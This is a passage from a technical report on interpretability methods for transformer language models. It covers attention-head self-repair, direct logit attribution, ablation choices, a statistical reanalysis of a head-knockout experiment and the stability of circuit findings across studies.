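An attention head can also compensate for a change to its own attention scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens. A head gives them weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and copies the values 1, 1 and 0 from them, so its output is 1. If researchers remove the score of either of the first two tokens, the softmax moves all the weight to the other and the output is still 1. The output changes only if they remove both scores.

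In the Colosseum prompt, this could hide the effect of blocking "Colosseum" if "country" also held information that favours "Italy".

Gradients have the same problem. Many methods for finding circuits use gradients to estimate the effects of thousands of ablations at once. If $s_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, $a_j$ is its score before the softmax, and $g_j$ is how strongly a logit $z$ responds to that weight, then

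$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

In the gradient for the first token, the second token's term is zero because the two tokens have equal values, and the third token's term is zero because that token has zero attention weight. The gradient is therefore zero, even though the head's whole output comes from the first two tokens.

Edin and colleagues correct this by calculating the gradient as if the attention were spread more evenly. If the weights were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, the gradient for the first token would be 0.4 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.08. The adjusted gradient approximates the effect of changing several scores together. Edin and colleagues also hold the normalisation scale constant during this step, which removes the repair that LayerNorm would cause.

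A third correction removes double counting in attention scores, which are products of queries and keys that both depend on the same residual stream. If an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, the product is 180, and setting the input to zero would lower it by 180. The ordinary gradient estimate is 360, because it counts the full effect through both the query and the key. The researchers divide this estimate by 2, which gives 180.

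With all three corrections, the method achieved the best results on the circuit-finding part of a public benchmark. The corrections are designed to identify components that matter jointly, so a component's high score doesn't mean that removing it alone would change the answer.

### Outputs that later layers erase

DLA can give a head a large score for writing a vector that a later component removes from the residual stream. Suppose an early head writes a vector that heads in the middle layers use. By chance, the vector also points partly towards "Italy", which gives the early head a DLA of 2. After the middle heads have read the vector, a later component writes its opposite and receives a DLA of −2. Neither has any lasting effect on "Italy". *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents this clean-up, which it calls memory management, for one head in a 4-layer transformer.

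Measuring the direct effect doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting the early head's output after the last layer would leave the later component's −2 in place, so the logit would fall by about 2. In a total ablation, the later component would have nothing to erase, so both the 2 and the −2 would disappear. If the vector had no other influence on "Italy", the logit would stay the same.

Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 2 here, but no other component has replaced the head's contribution, because the head was not supporting "Italy" before it was removed. A gap between DLA and total effect can therefore mean either that the model replaced a useful contribution or that it never used the contribution, and the size of the gap doesn't show which.

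Erasure also seems to contribute to the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues interpret the weaker negative contributions of later MLPs this way. Rushing and Nanda traced MLP erasure to small sets of neurons, but the neurons differed between prompts, so researchers can't use one list to exclude the erasing neurons for every prompt.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* recommends testing prompts with different correct answers. A vector that points towards "Italy" by chance will probably point away from some other answers, so its average DLA over many of them should be close to zero. A head that retrieves countries would raise "Italy" on one prompt and "India" on another, so its average would stay positive. Seven landmarks, some of which may share a country, provide little data for this test. The paper also recommends measuring total effects alongside DLA.

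### Too much credit for late layers

Even without erasure or repair, direct logit attribution favours components near the end of the model, because it gives an early head no credit for information that later heads copy to the final token.

According to *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), models mostly compute with vectors that don't line up with vocabulary tokens, and only the last few layers write the prediction in vectors that do. Earlier components may therefore do necessary work that barely shows up when their outputs are projected onto the vocabulary, which is another reason attribution can differ from the effect of removing a head.

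This bias is consistent with the finding that DLA and ablation agree best in late layers. DLA may rank the components within a late layer fairly well but still overstate their importance relative to components in earlier layers.

Oskin also trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and treated each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head as a separate component. The number of components that mattered depended on the measure. When he summed positive and negative contributions, 53 components supplied 90% of the logit for an average prediction. Removing 13 was enough to change the answer, while the original answer could be produced with only 8 components at the final position and every other component there set to zero. Eight random components did not produce it for any of the 115 predictions tested. Oskin left out the Pythia models because his method assumes that each MLP receives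 the output of attention in the same layer, so these counts may not apply to the Pythia model in which Chughtai and colleagues classified heads.

In bigger models, a component's large direct contribution can also overstate its importance. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how a Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions and measured the total effect of the 45 components with the largest direct effects. The top two had total effects much smaller than their direct effects.

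*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) measured something other than DLA, although its results seem to make a stronger case against DLA. The study examined a transformer that takes numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. Van Breda and Acar ranked the model's components by what they call direct logit attribution, then started with every component ablated and restored them in that order. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of its components to recover. A search that tested combinations of components found much smaller circuits, such as one with 57 components for the sine function.

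They use "DLA" to mean the change in a logit after replacing one component's output, which is a total effect. They also studied the encoder, which reads the data. Its outputs affect the prediction only through the decoder, so they make no direct contribution to the logits that a projection could measure. The result is evidence that ranking components by their individual total effects can fail to identify a working circuit. This would be expected if components can replace one another, since each may seem unnecessary while the others are present. The result is not evidence about how well circuits based on projection would perform.

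### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The effect of removing a head also depends on what researchers replace its output with. They can use zeros, the head's average output over many inputs, or its output on another input (resample ablation).

The table uses an invented head that adds 2 to the logit of "Italy" on the Colosseum prompt. Suppose it adds 1.5 on average over all prompts about countries, 0.1 on average over ordinary text, and 1.2 on the Taj Mahal prompt.

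| What replaces the head's output | Still added to "Italy" | Direct contribution removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 2.0 |
| Its average over ordinary text | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Its average over prompts about countries | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Its output on the Taj Mahal prompt | 1.2 | 0.8 |

This head mostly promotes countries in general. Zero ablation removes that contribution, but replacing the head's output with its average over prompts about countries keeps it and removes only what is specific to the Colosseum. A relation head could therefore seem essential under one ablation and irrelevant under the other. Both results would be correct, because each ablation compares the normal run with a different alternative.

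Zero ablation is simple, and the direct contribution it removes equals the head's DLA, which is convenient for an accounting like that of Gupta and colleagues. But later layers may never have received an output of zero from this head during training, so some of the damage can come from an unfamiliar internal state rather than missing information.

Zero ablation also affects the normalisation most. Rushing and Nanda compared the three methods on one head of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens for which the head had the largest DLA. Zero ablation lowered $\sigma$ on every one of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. Zero-ablating another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's DLA was positive. No later component could have responded, so the amplification of the remaining outputs must have outweighed the loss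 of the head.

Resample ablation gives later layers an output that the head produces on another input, but that output also carries information from that input. An output from the Taj Mahal prompt may promote "India" as well as remove support for "Italy". The results therefore vary with the chosen input, and McGrath and colleagues needed many replacements to average out the noise.

A replacement can also preserve information it is meant to remove. van Breda and Acar checked for this by ablating every component they were studying at once. For the sine function, this should have removed the correct token from the model's top three choices, where it had always been. Mean ablation did remove it. But the token stayed in the top three for 24% of formulas when the replacement was an average over inputs that used other functions instead of sine, and for 70% when it was an output from the most similar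 function, cosine. Because these last two replacements still contained much of the information about sine, they would have made any single component seem less important.

They recommend mean ablation, which more often produced circuits that passed their tests. Their model has a vocabulary of only about 20 tokens, so this result may not hold for language models. For factual recall, the choice of replacement output should depend on which part of the fact researchers want to remove. They can test whether a head depends on the subject by replacing its output with its output for another landmark. Keeping the landmark and changing the relation tests whether the head depends on the relation.

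### Which question each measure answers

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| DLA | How much of the logit in this run came directly from the head? |
| Direct effect | How would the logit change if the head's output were absent only from the final sum? |
| Total effect of one head | How would the logit change if the model had to work without the head's usual output? |
| Total effect of several heads together | Does the model depend on the group, even if it can do without each member? |

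Chughtai and colleagues removed only the direct contributions of subject heads, which tested how much the final sum relied on those contributions. The loss might have been lower if later components had been able to respond to the removal, or higher if some of them needed the subject heads' output. We therefore can't infer from their loss results how well Pythia-2.8b would recall facts without its subject heads.

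Studies often stop at DLA partly because a single run gives the DLA of every head, whereas total effects require a separate run for each head or group. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tried to avoid these separate runs by tracing the direction for the correct token backwards through the model, so that one forward and one backward pass estimate both direct and indirect contributions. On long reading-comprehension prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

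Jantsch and colleagues compared the estimates with exact total effects for all 1,024 heads on 200 prompts like the one with Mary and John. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The agreement between the full rankings was only 0.39, which they attribute to about 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. Such estimates could narrow a search to a few dozen heads, which researchers could then ablate one by one and in groups.

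## What eighteen rank changes can and cannot show

Chughtai and colleagues blocked the relation tokens' attention to the subject and published eighteen pairs of ranks, from three prompts for each of six heads. Their table lists an average change of +167 places. They report no standard error or statistical test, so the statistics below were calculated for this report from their published ranks, except those credited to other studies.

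The model gives the same ranks every time it runs, so the average of +167 is exact for these eighteen cases. It is uncertain only as an estimate for other landmarks, athletes or heads. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language model test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Here, the six prompts would be a sample of all the factual prompts the researchers could have used. This assumption is necessary for claiming that relation tokens usually carry information about the subject, but not for claiming that L21H23 changed on the Colosseum prompt.

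### The row behind the average

The correct attribute's rank worsened in eleven rows, improved in three and stayed the same in four. The median change was +2. The eighteen changes add up to 3,013 places, and 2,860 of these, or 95%, come from L26H8 on the Taj Mahal prompt. Without that row, the average change is +9.

Data like these have heavy tails, so a few extreme values largely determine the average. The average rank before the block was 1,279, but seventeen of the eighteen ranks were 129 or better.

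The standard error estimates how much an average would vary between samples. The changes have a standard deviation of about 673, and dividing this by the square root of 18 gives a standard error of 159. The 95% confidence interval runs from −167 to +502, which ranges from a large improvement to a large decline.

A larger rank change in the Taj Mahal row would not have made the result more convincing. The t-statistic is the average change divided by its standard error, and here it is 1.06. If only one of the eighteen rows had changed, the t-statistic would be exactly 1 whether that row moved by 10 places or 10,000, because the average and its standard error both grow in proportion to the change.

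The rank change of +2,860 also reflects a tiny change in the head's output, since the head's largest contribution from the relation to any token was 0.007 logits. If its contributions to the whole vocabulary follow a bell curve centred on zero, a shift of about 0.0002 logits would move "India" from about 45% of the way down the list to about 51%.

### Ranks on a logarithmic scale

A logarithmic scale gives less weight to moves so far down the list, because it measures proportional changes. If $r$ is the rank before the block and $r'$ the rank during it, both counted from 0, the change in doublings is

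$$\Delta = \log_2(r' + 1) - \log_2(r + 1)$$

Moving from rank 0 to rank 1 counts as one doubling, as does moving from rank 63 to rank 127. The table lists the changes by prompt. The heads, in order, are L22H15, L17H30 and L18H25 for the athletes, and L23H22, L26H8 and L21H23 for the landmarks.

| Prompt | Changes in rank | Changes in doublings | Average doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | −1, +9, +2 | −1.00, +0.27, +0.05 | −0.23 |
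| Mike Trout | +2, +84, −45 | +1.00, +1.32, −0.61 | +0.57 |
| Tom Brady | +9, +6, −9 | +3.32, +0.25, −0.13 | +1.15 |
| The Colosseum | +15, +2, +77 | +4.00, +1.00, +6.29 | +3.76 |
| The Eiffel Tower | 0, 0, +2 | 0, 0, +0.74 | +0.25 |
| The Taj Mahal | 0, +2,860, 0 | 0, +0.17, 0 | +0.06 |

The average rise is 0.93 doublings, which multiplies $r + 1$ by about 1.9. The Taj Mahal row now has very little effect on the average, but the Colosseum prompt accounts for 68% of the total rise. Without it, the average falls to 0.36 doublings.

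### Different tests, different answers

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if there were no real effect and the assumptions of the test held. Researchers often call a result statistically significant when this is below 0.05. On these data, the answer depends on the choice of test:

| Test | What counts as one observation | What the test uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
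| t-test | A head on a prompt | Change in rank | 0.31 |
| Sign test | A head on a prompt | Direction of change | 0.057 |
| Wilcoxon test | A head on a prompt | Direction and order of size | 0.04 |
| t-test | A head on a prompt | Doublings | 0.05 |
| t-test | A head | Average doublings | 0.05 |
| t-test | A prompt | Average doublings | 0.18 |
| Sign test | A prompt | Direction of average rank change | 0.03 |
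| Sign test | A prompt | Direction of average doublings | 0.22 |

The sign test ignores the size of each change and leaves out the four rows with no change. Eleven of the remaining fourteen got worse, and fourteen fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 5.7% of the time. The Wilcoxon test sorts the changes by size and compares the positions of the rises with those of the falls. The sign test counts +2,860 as one rise, and the Wilcoxon test counts it as the largest change, so it can't dominate either result.

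The last two lines of the table differ because of the Michael Jordan prompt. Its three rank changes add up to +10, but its average in doublings is negative, because "basketball" moving from rank 1 to rank 0 counts for more than the two small declines further down. All six prompts got worse on average when measured in ranks, but only five did when measured in doublings, which raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.22.

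Someone who tried several of these tests and reported the most favourable one could easily present chance as a finding. Three independent tests of a nonexistent effect would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 14% of the time. The exact figure would differ here because the tests share the same data, but the problem remains. Choosing a logarithmic scale raises the same problem, because the case for it is much easier to see after looking at the Taj Mahal row. None of these p-values should count as the result of a planned test.

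### Ranks that can only get worse

In five of the eighteen rows, the correct attribute was already at rank 0 before the block, so it could only stay there or fall. Three fell, to ranks 9, 15 and 77. These five rows account for 82% of the total rise in doublings. Without them, the average rise is 0.23 doublings, and the sign test gives p = 0.23.

This floor effect can make random disturbance look like a decline. If five tokens have nearly equal contributions and the block shuffles them at random, a token that started at rank 0 will end up at rank 2 on average, with an average rise of about 1.4 doublings, even if the relation tokens have lost no information about the subject. The logarithmic scale makes this worse because it gives the most weight to changes at the top.

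The sign test has the same weakness. It assumes that rises and falls are equally likely when the block has no real effect, which isn't true at rank 0.

Reordering among nearly tied tokens can't easily explain the largest declines, though. For L23H22 on the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" fell from rank 0 to rank 15, even though it led the next token by 0.07 logits before the block. That lead is about four times the gap between the first and fifth tokens for L22H15 on the Mike Trout prompt. Discarding all the rows that started at rank 0 would therefore remove some of the best evidence of an effect along with the bias.

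### Eighteen rows from six prompts

The eighteen rows are not independent observations, because the same blocked run can supply the ranks for all three heads on a prompt, and anything unusual about that prompt can affect all three. For example, the ranks for all three heads got worse on the Colosseum prompt, while two didn't change on the Eiffel Tower prompt.

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Clark, 1973) criticised experiments that tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about language in general. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) explains Clark's point that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies just as people do, so a statistical analysis has to account for both.

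Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark used. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One researcher happens to pick easy nouns and hard verbs, while another picks the reverse. With hundreds of participants, each can get a highly significant result, and the two results will contradict each other. Adding participants makes each researcher surer about the chosen words but provides no new information about other words.

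In the knockout experiment, the heads are like the participants and the prompts are like the words. Measuring a hundred heads on the Colosseum prompt would show precisely what happens on that prompt, but not for other landmarks.

In an example from Barr and colleagues, a researcher compares two recipes by feeding both to a cat each day for 28 days, which gives 56 measurements. An ordinary t-test on these gives p = 0.09. But the researcher used only seven cats, so the measurements are weaker evidence about cats in general than their number suggests.

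Clustered standard errors correct for this kind of grouping. Miller's formula starts with the ordinary standard error and adds the products of deviations within each group:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(\Delta_{i,c} - \bar{\Delta})(\Delta_{j,c} - \bar{\Delta})}$$

Here $c$ is a prompt, $i$ and $j$ are two of its heads, $\bar{\Delta}$ is the overall average rank change and $n$ is 18. If the rank changes for two heads on the same prompt are both above the average, or both below it, the product of their deviations is positive and the standard error grows. If the rank changes for heads on the same prompt are unrelated, these products roughly cancel.

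The standard error of the average rank change, measured in doublings, is 0.43 if the eighteen rows are treated as independent and 0.56 if they are clustered by prompt. The clustered formula tends to underestimate the error when there are only a few groups. Averaging the three heads on each prompt and using the six averages as the data gives a standard error of 0.60, and the p-value of 0.18 is based on this figure. With that standard error, the eighteen rows contain about as much information as nine independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the average rise runs from −0.61 to 2.47 doublings.

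The correction can be larger in ordinary evaluations. Miller found that the clustered standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, was 3.05 times the unclustered one.

Grouping by prompt doesn't account for each head appearing three times. Clark proposed a statistic called min-F′ that allows for both kinds of repetition. An equivalent calculation squares the standard errors from the six head averages (0.36) and the six prompt averages (0.60), adds the squares, and takes the square root. This gives a combined standard error of 0.70 and a p of about 0.22. The result is approximate because each head appears with the prompts for just one relation. It may also be too cautious. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found min-F′ very conservative when materials or participants varied little. They also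 found that allowing for only one of these sources of variation could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

The right unit of analysis, and so the sample size, depends on the claim. A claim about other landmarks and athletes rests on six prompts, a claim about factual relations in general rests on two relations, and a claim about language models rests on one trained model.

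### Heads chosen from the same data

Chughtai and colleagues list the top tokens for "a selection" of heads and prompts, and five of the six heads in the knockout table come from that list. They don't explain how they made the selection, and they classified the heads as mixed on the same dataset that these prompts come from. A mixed head's relation tokens therefore likely favoured the right answer before the block.

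Heads chosen for a high score will usually score lower under a new condition because of regression to the mean, since some of the original score was specific to the first condition. Suppose that half of the variation between heads is stable and the other half changes with any disturbance to the model. A head that scored 0.4 logits above average before the block would then score about 0.2 above average under any block, including one unrelated to the subject.

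We can't estimate the size of this bias from the table. It could be small, since a head's specialty is probably quite stable. The researchers also don't seem to have simply picked the strongest cases, because the right sport ranked no better than 58th for L18H25's relation tokens before they blocked attention. Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing the heads on one set of prompts and blocking attention on another.

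### How many prompts would be enough

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. To detect an average change of $\delta$ when prompts vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of prompts required is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\, \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

This is a simple case of a formula Miller gives for comparing two models. The two $z$ values are 1.96 for a 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 for 80% power. Miller's version also accounts for the randomness of sampled answers, which drops out here because the ranks come directly from the model's internal values.

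The six prompt averages have a mean of 0.93 doublings and a standard deviation of 1.47. The formula gives $2.80^2 \times 1.47^2 / 0.93^2$, or about 20 prompts, to detect an effect of this size. An effect half as large would take four times as many, about 80.

With only six prompts, a real effect of 0.93 doublings would produce a p-value below 0.05 roughly one time in four. At the same spread, the measured average would have to reach 1.54 doublings to be significant, so any significant result would overstate that effect by at least two thirds. A p-value of 0.18 could therefore easily occur even if propagation were common, and it shouldn't count as evidence that propagation is rare.

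Adding prompts would lower the standard error more than adding heads. Doubling the prompts to twelve, with three heads each, would lower it from 0.60 to 0.42. Even an unlimited number of heads on the current six prompts would lower it only to 0.49, judging by how much the rank changes vary between prompts and between heads on the same prompt.

These estimates are rough because they rely on a spread measured from six prompts. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.9 to 3.6 doublings. Detecting an effect of 0.93 doublings could therefore take as few as 8 prompts or as many as 120.

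The researchers already had about enough prompts for the larger effect. Their dataset has 22 prompts for the two relations in the table, but the table covers only six of them. The full set of 106 prompts exceeds 80, although it would count for fewer than 106 independent prompts because the same landmarks appear under the country, city and continent relations.

### A better experiment

A stronger experiment would randomly sample subjects from a predefined list, covering several relations. The researchers could draw 100 prompts, use 20 to choose the heads and keep the other 80 for the test. They would also have to decide beforehand which outcome and which analysis would settle the question. Barr and colleagues recommend this for any study meant to confirm a hypothesis rather than look for one.

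The sample should include different wordings too. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 15 words. It was right 61.2% of the time with one wording and 88.6% with another, over 500 trials each. The usual margin of error for the first figure is only about 4 percentage points because it reflects differences between lists, not wordings. The margin of error in a knockout experiment that always uses "is in the country of" would also leave out the effect of wording.

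Each of the 80 prompts would need three runs:

1. One run would have no block.
2. In another, the earlier relation tokens could not attend to the subject.
3. In the control run, the same relation tokens could not attend to an unrelated phrase before the subject.

The control phrase should have about as many tokens as the subject and normally receive about as much attention from the relation tokens. It also shouldn't include the prompt's first token, because that token is an attention sink and blocking attention to it would be unusually damaging. Subtracting the control's effect would remove much of the general disruption, along with some of the floor effect and regression to the mean, since both blocks start from the same normal run.

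The main outcome should be a logit contribution rather than a rank. For the Colosseum, this could be the amount a head adds to the "Italy" logit from the relation tokens, minus the average amount it adds for other countries. On this scale, the Taj Mahal row for L26H8 would probably be close to zero. Researchers could report the change in rank, measured in doublings, as a second outcome to show whether the head still ranks the right answer near the top.

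A mixed-effects model could then analyse all the heads and prompts together. If $D_{hp}$ is the change for head $h$ on prompt $p$ under the subject block minus the change under the control block, a simple version is

$$D_{hp} = \beta + u_h + v_p + \varepsilon_{hp}$$

The average effect is $\beta$. The term $u_h$ allows some heads to respond more than others, $v_p$ does the same for prompts, and $\varepsilon_{hp}$ is whatever remains. With several relations, the model would need another term for each relation, because heads specialise.

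If the researchers modelled the three runs directly instead of taking differences, they would have to let the effect of the block vary across both heads and prompts. Letting only the starting levels vary is a common mistake, and Barr and colleagues found that it can produce "catastrophically high" rates of false positives.

Researchers have begun to apply these statistical models to language models. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses them to separate the effects of the prompt, the model and random sampling, and warns that ignoring one source of variation can make the effect of another look larger than it is. For simpler analyses, *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library that uses decades-old methods to calculate clustered standard errors and statistical power.

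A mixed-effects model can't make up for a small number of groups. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) analysed 3,035 observations from only five language models to study how prompt length affects failure rates, so it treated its estimate of how much the effect differs between models as descriptive. An estimate of how much an effect differs between six heads would require the same caution, however many prompts researchers tested.

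With enough prompts, the estimated spread of $v_p$ could be as informative as the average. A small effect on nearly every prompt would suggest that relation tokens routinely pick up information about the subject, while a large effect on a few prompts and almost none on the rest would suggest that the model uses this route only for some facts. The published ranks look more like the second pattern, with 3.76 doublings for the Colosseum and an average of 0.36 for the other five prompts, but one landmark isn't enough to establish it.

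## How head findings vary with prompts, methods and training runs

Several research groups have measured how much findings about heads and circuits vary. They repeated an analysis with different prompts, a different method or a newly trained model, and checked whether they found the same components. Most studied whole circuits on simpler tasks, and only one group used factual recall.

### Noise, real differences and redundancy

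When a head looks important in one analysis and unimportant in another, the simplest explanation is sampling noise. Suppose the head adds 1 logit to the right answer on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across prompts. An average over 16 prompts then has a standard error of 0.5, so one researcher could easily measure 0.5 and another 1.5. With 1,600 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.05 and the disagreement mostly disappears.

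A head may behave differently on different prompts. L22H17 in Pythia-2.8b extracts basketball but no other sport, so it should contribute nothing for tennis players. Suppose it adds 3 logits for basketball players and 0 for everyone else, and a third of the athletes play basketball. Its average contribution is then 1 logit. With 1,000 athletes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.91 to 1.09, which excludes both 0 and 3, the only amounts the head adds. The average also depends on the mix of athletes, and would be 2.4 if four fifths of them played basketball.

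Redundancy among heads can change a result even when the prompts stay the same. Suppose heads A and B can each raise the correct answer's logit by 3, and each fully compensates if the other is removed. Removing one head has no effect, but removing both lowers the logit by 3. A method that removes components one at a time, and restores only those whose removal lowers the logit, will discard the first head it tests and keep the second. Two runs that test the heads in opposite orders will therefore keep different heads.

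Using more prompts reduces only sampling noise. To find real differences, researchers have to compare types of prompt, such as those about basketball players and those about tennis players. Finding redundancy requires removing components together or testing whether one circuit can perform another's function.

### Resampled and reworded prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as a problem of estimation. A component $e$ gets a score on each prompt $x$, which is the change in the output after a resample ablation with its value on an altered prompt $x'$:

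$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $M_e$ is the component's value and $Y$ is a measure of the output, such as a logit difference. A claim about the task in general concerns the average score over all the prompts and alterations that researchers could have used:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\,[S(e, x, x')]$$

Researchers can only estimate $\mu_e$ from the prompts they have. They then turn the estimates into a circuit using a selection rule, such as keeping the highest-scoring components.

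Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for the connections between components in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the scores from gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The selection rule is probably a bigger problem than the variation across prompts. Even with a standard deviation of half the mean, an average over 100 prompts would have a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But if the cutoff is 0.10 and dozens of connections have averages between 0.09 and 0.11, errors of 0.01 are enough to change which of them enter the circuit.

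To see how much the circuits changed, the researchers made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, then searched for a circuit using each one. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. The table gives the average index for three tasks: completing the sentence about Mary and John, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date with a year later than a given one. The last column gives the share of prompts on which a bootstrap circuit's prediction differed from the full model's.

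| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases | Error of bootstrap circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Mary and John | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Mary and John | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% |
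| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 75% |

The overall averages were 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The paraphrase average leaves out verb agreement, which had no paraphrases. On the five rows with all three measurements, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

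Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual connections vary with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to new wording. But the bootstrap should imitate the variation between new datasets, so the first two columns should be similar. For the Mary and John task in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from new datasets had an error of only 15%, compared with 66% for the bootstrap circuits, so something else probably differed as well.

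The researchers also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. The bootstrap column supports this, but it compares a GPT-2 circuit that mostly works with Llama circuits that usually give a different prediction from the full model. On the new datasets, where both models' circuits worked fairly well, overlap was nearly the same for the two models, at 0.88 and 0.86. The verb agreement results show that a circuit can be fairly stable and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour.

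### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap could mean that a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, or that a search returns different parts of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tried to distinguish these explanations with a copying task. A model receives a series of random words, then the first few words again, and has to predict the word that followed them the first time. The rule is the same for every word, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task.

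They made three independent datasets for each of four frequency bands and for a mixed control condition. They then searched for a circuit on each dataset in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tests connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the output.

In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, and two from different bands had 0.366. An overlap of 0.385 means that two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their connections, while two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.014. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032, and the gap was distinguishable from zero in each model. A researcher who compared only the connections could therefore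 conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

The researchers then tested whether the extra connections help mainly on the band where they were found. They started with the core of connections found in all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. The average gain on the other conditions was 81% of the gain on the connections' own band in the smallest model and 97% in the largest. Only 1–2% of the connections found in a single band appeared in all three searches of that band. Most of these connections therefore seem to be interchangeable parts that the search kept by chance.

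This is good evidence for redundancy, partly because the researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list. In the six models where direct ablations confirmed that the model used different components for each rule, the tests detected differences in both structure and behaviour.

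The copying circuits weren't equally accurate, however. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with less common words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, while circuits found with more common words were 71.7% accurate on less common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the circuits for less common words kept more connections. Two circuits can therefore be part of the same mechanism even if one captures less of it.

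Factual recall probably involves more real differences between heads than copying does, since a model retrieves a separate fact for each subject. But the transfer test would work for recall too. If two studies list different heads for "plays the sport of", researchers could test each set of heads on the other study's athletes before concluding that the model uses two mechanisms.

### The choice of ablation and score

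Faithfulness is the usual measure of whether a circuit explains a model's behaviour. Researchers typically ablate everything outside the circuit and check how much of the behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that this requires:

- the level of detail, such as layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate a component's whole output, a single connection or a longer path
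- the replacement value, such as zero, an average, noise or the value on another prompt
- whether to intervene at all tokens or only at specific ones
- whether to damage a normal run or restore parts of a damaged one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared the methods of well-known circuit studies and found that no two studies made all of these choices the same way. One study intervened at specific tokens to find its circuit but at all tokens to evaluate it. Two faithfulness scores can therefore differ because of the researchers' choices, even if the circuits explain the model equally well. The same problem arises in factual recall, where Geva and colleagues blocked every head in nine layers at specific tokens, while Chughtai and colleagues removed only the direct contributions of selected heads.

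Méloux and colleagues later tested how such choices affect which circuit a search finds. They ran seven versions of a gradient-based search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For the task with years, one version returned 10 connections and another returned 28. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet had similar error rates, each disagreeing with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts. Different connections might therefore be performing the same function. For the task with Mary and John, two versions shared only one connection, but both circuits had errors of at least 69%, so the difference between them is weak evidence about the model's mechanism.

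The researchers also varied several choices at once for the task with years in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 possible connections. Only 464 connections appeared in any of the 330 circuits, and 94 of them appeared in at least 30% of circuits. The most common one, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. Most connections were therefore excluded as unimportant in every search, but the results for many of the rest differed between searches.

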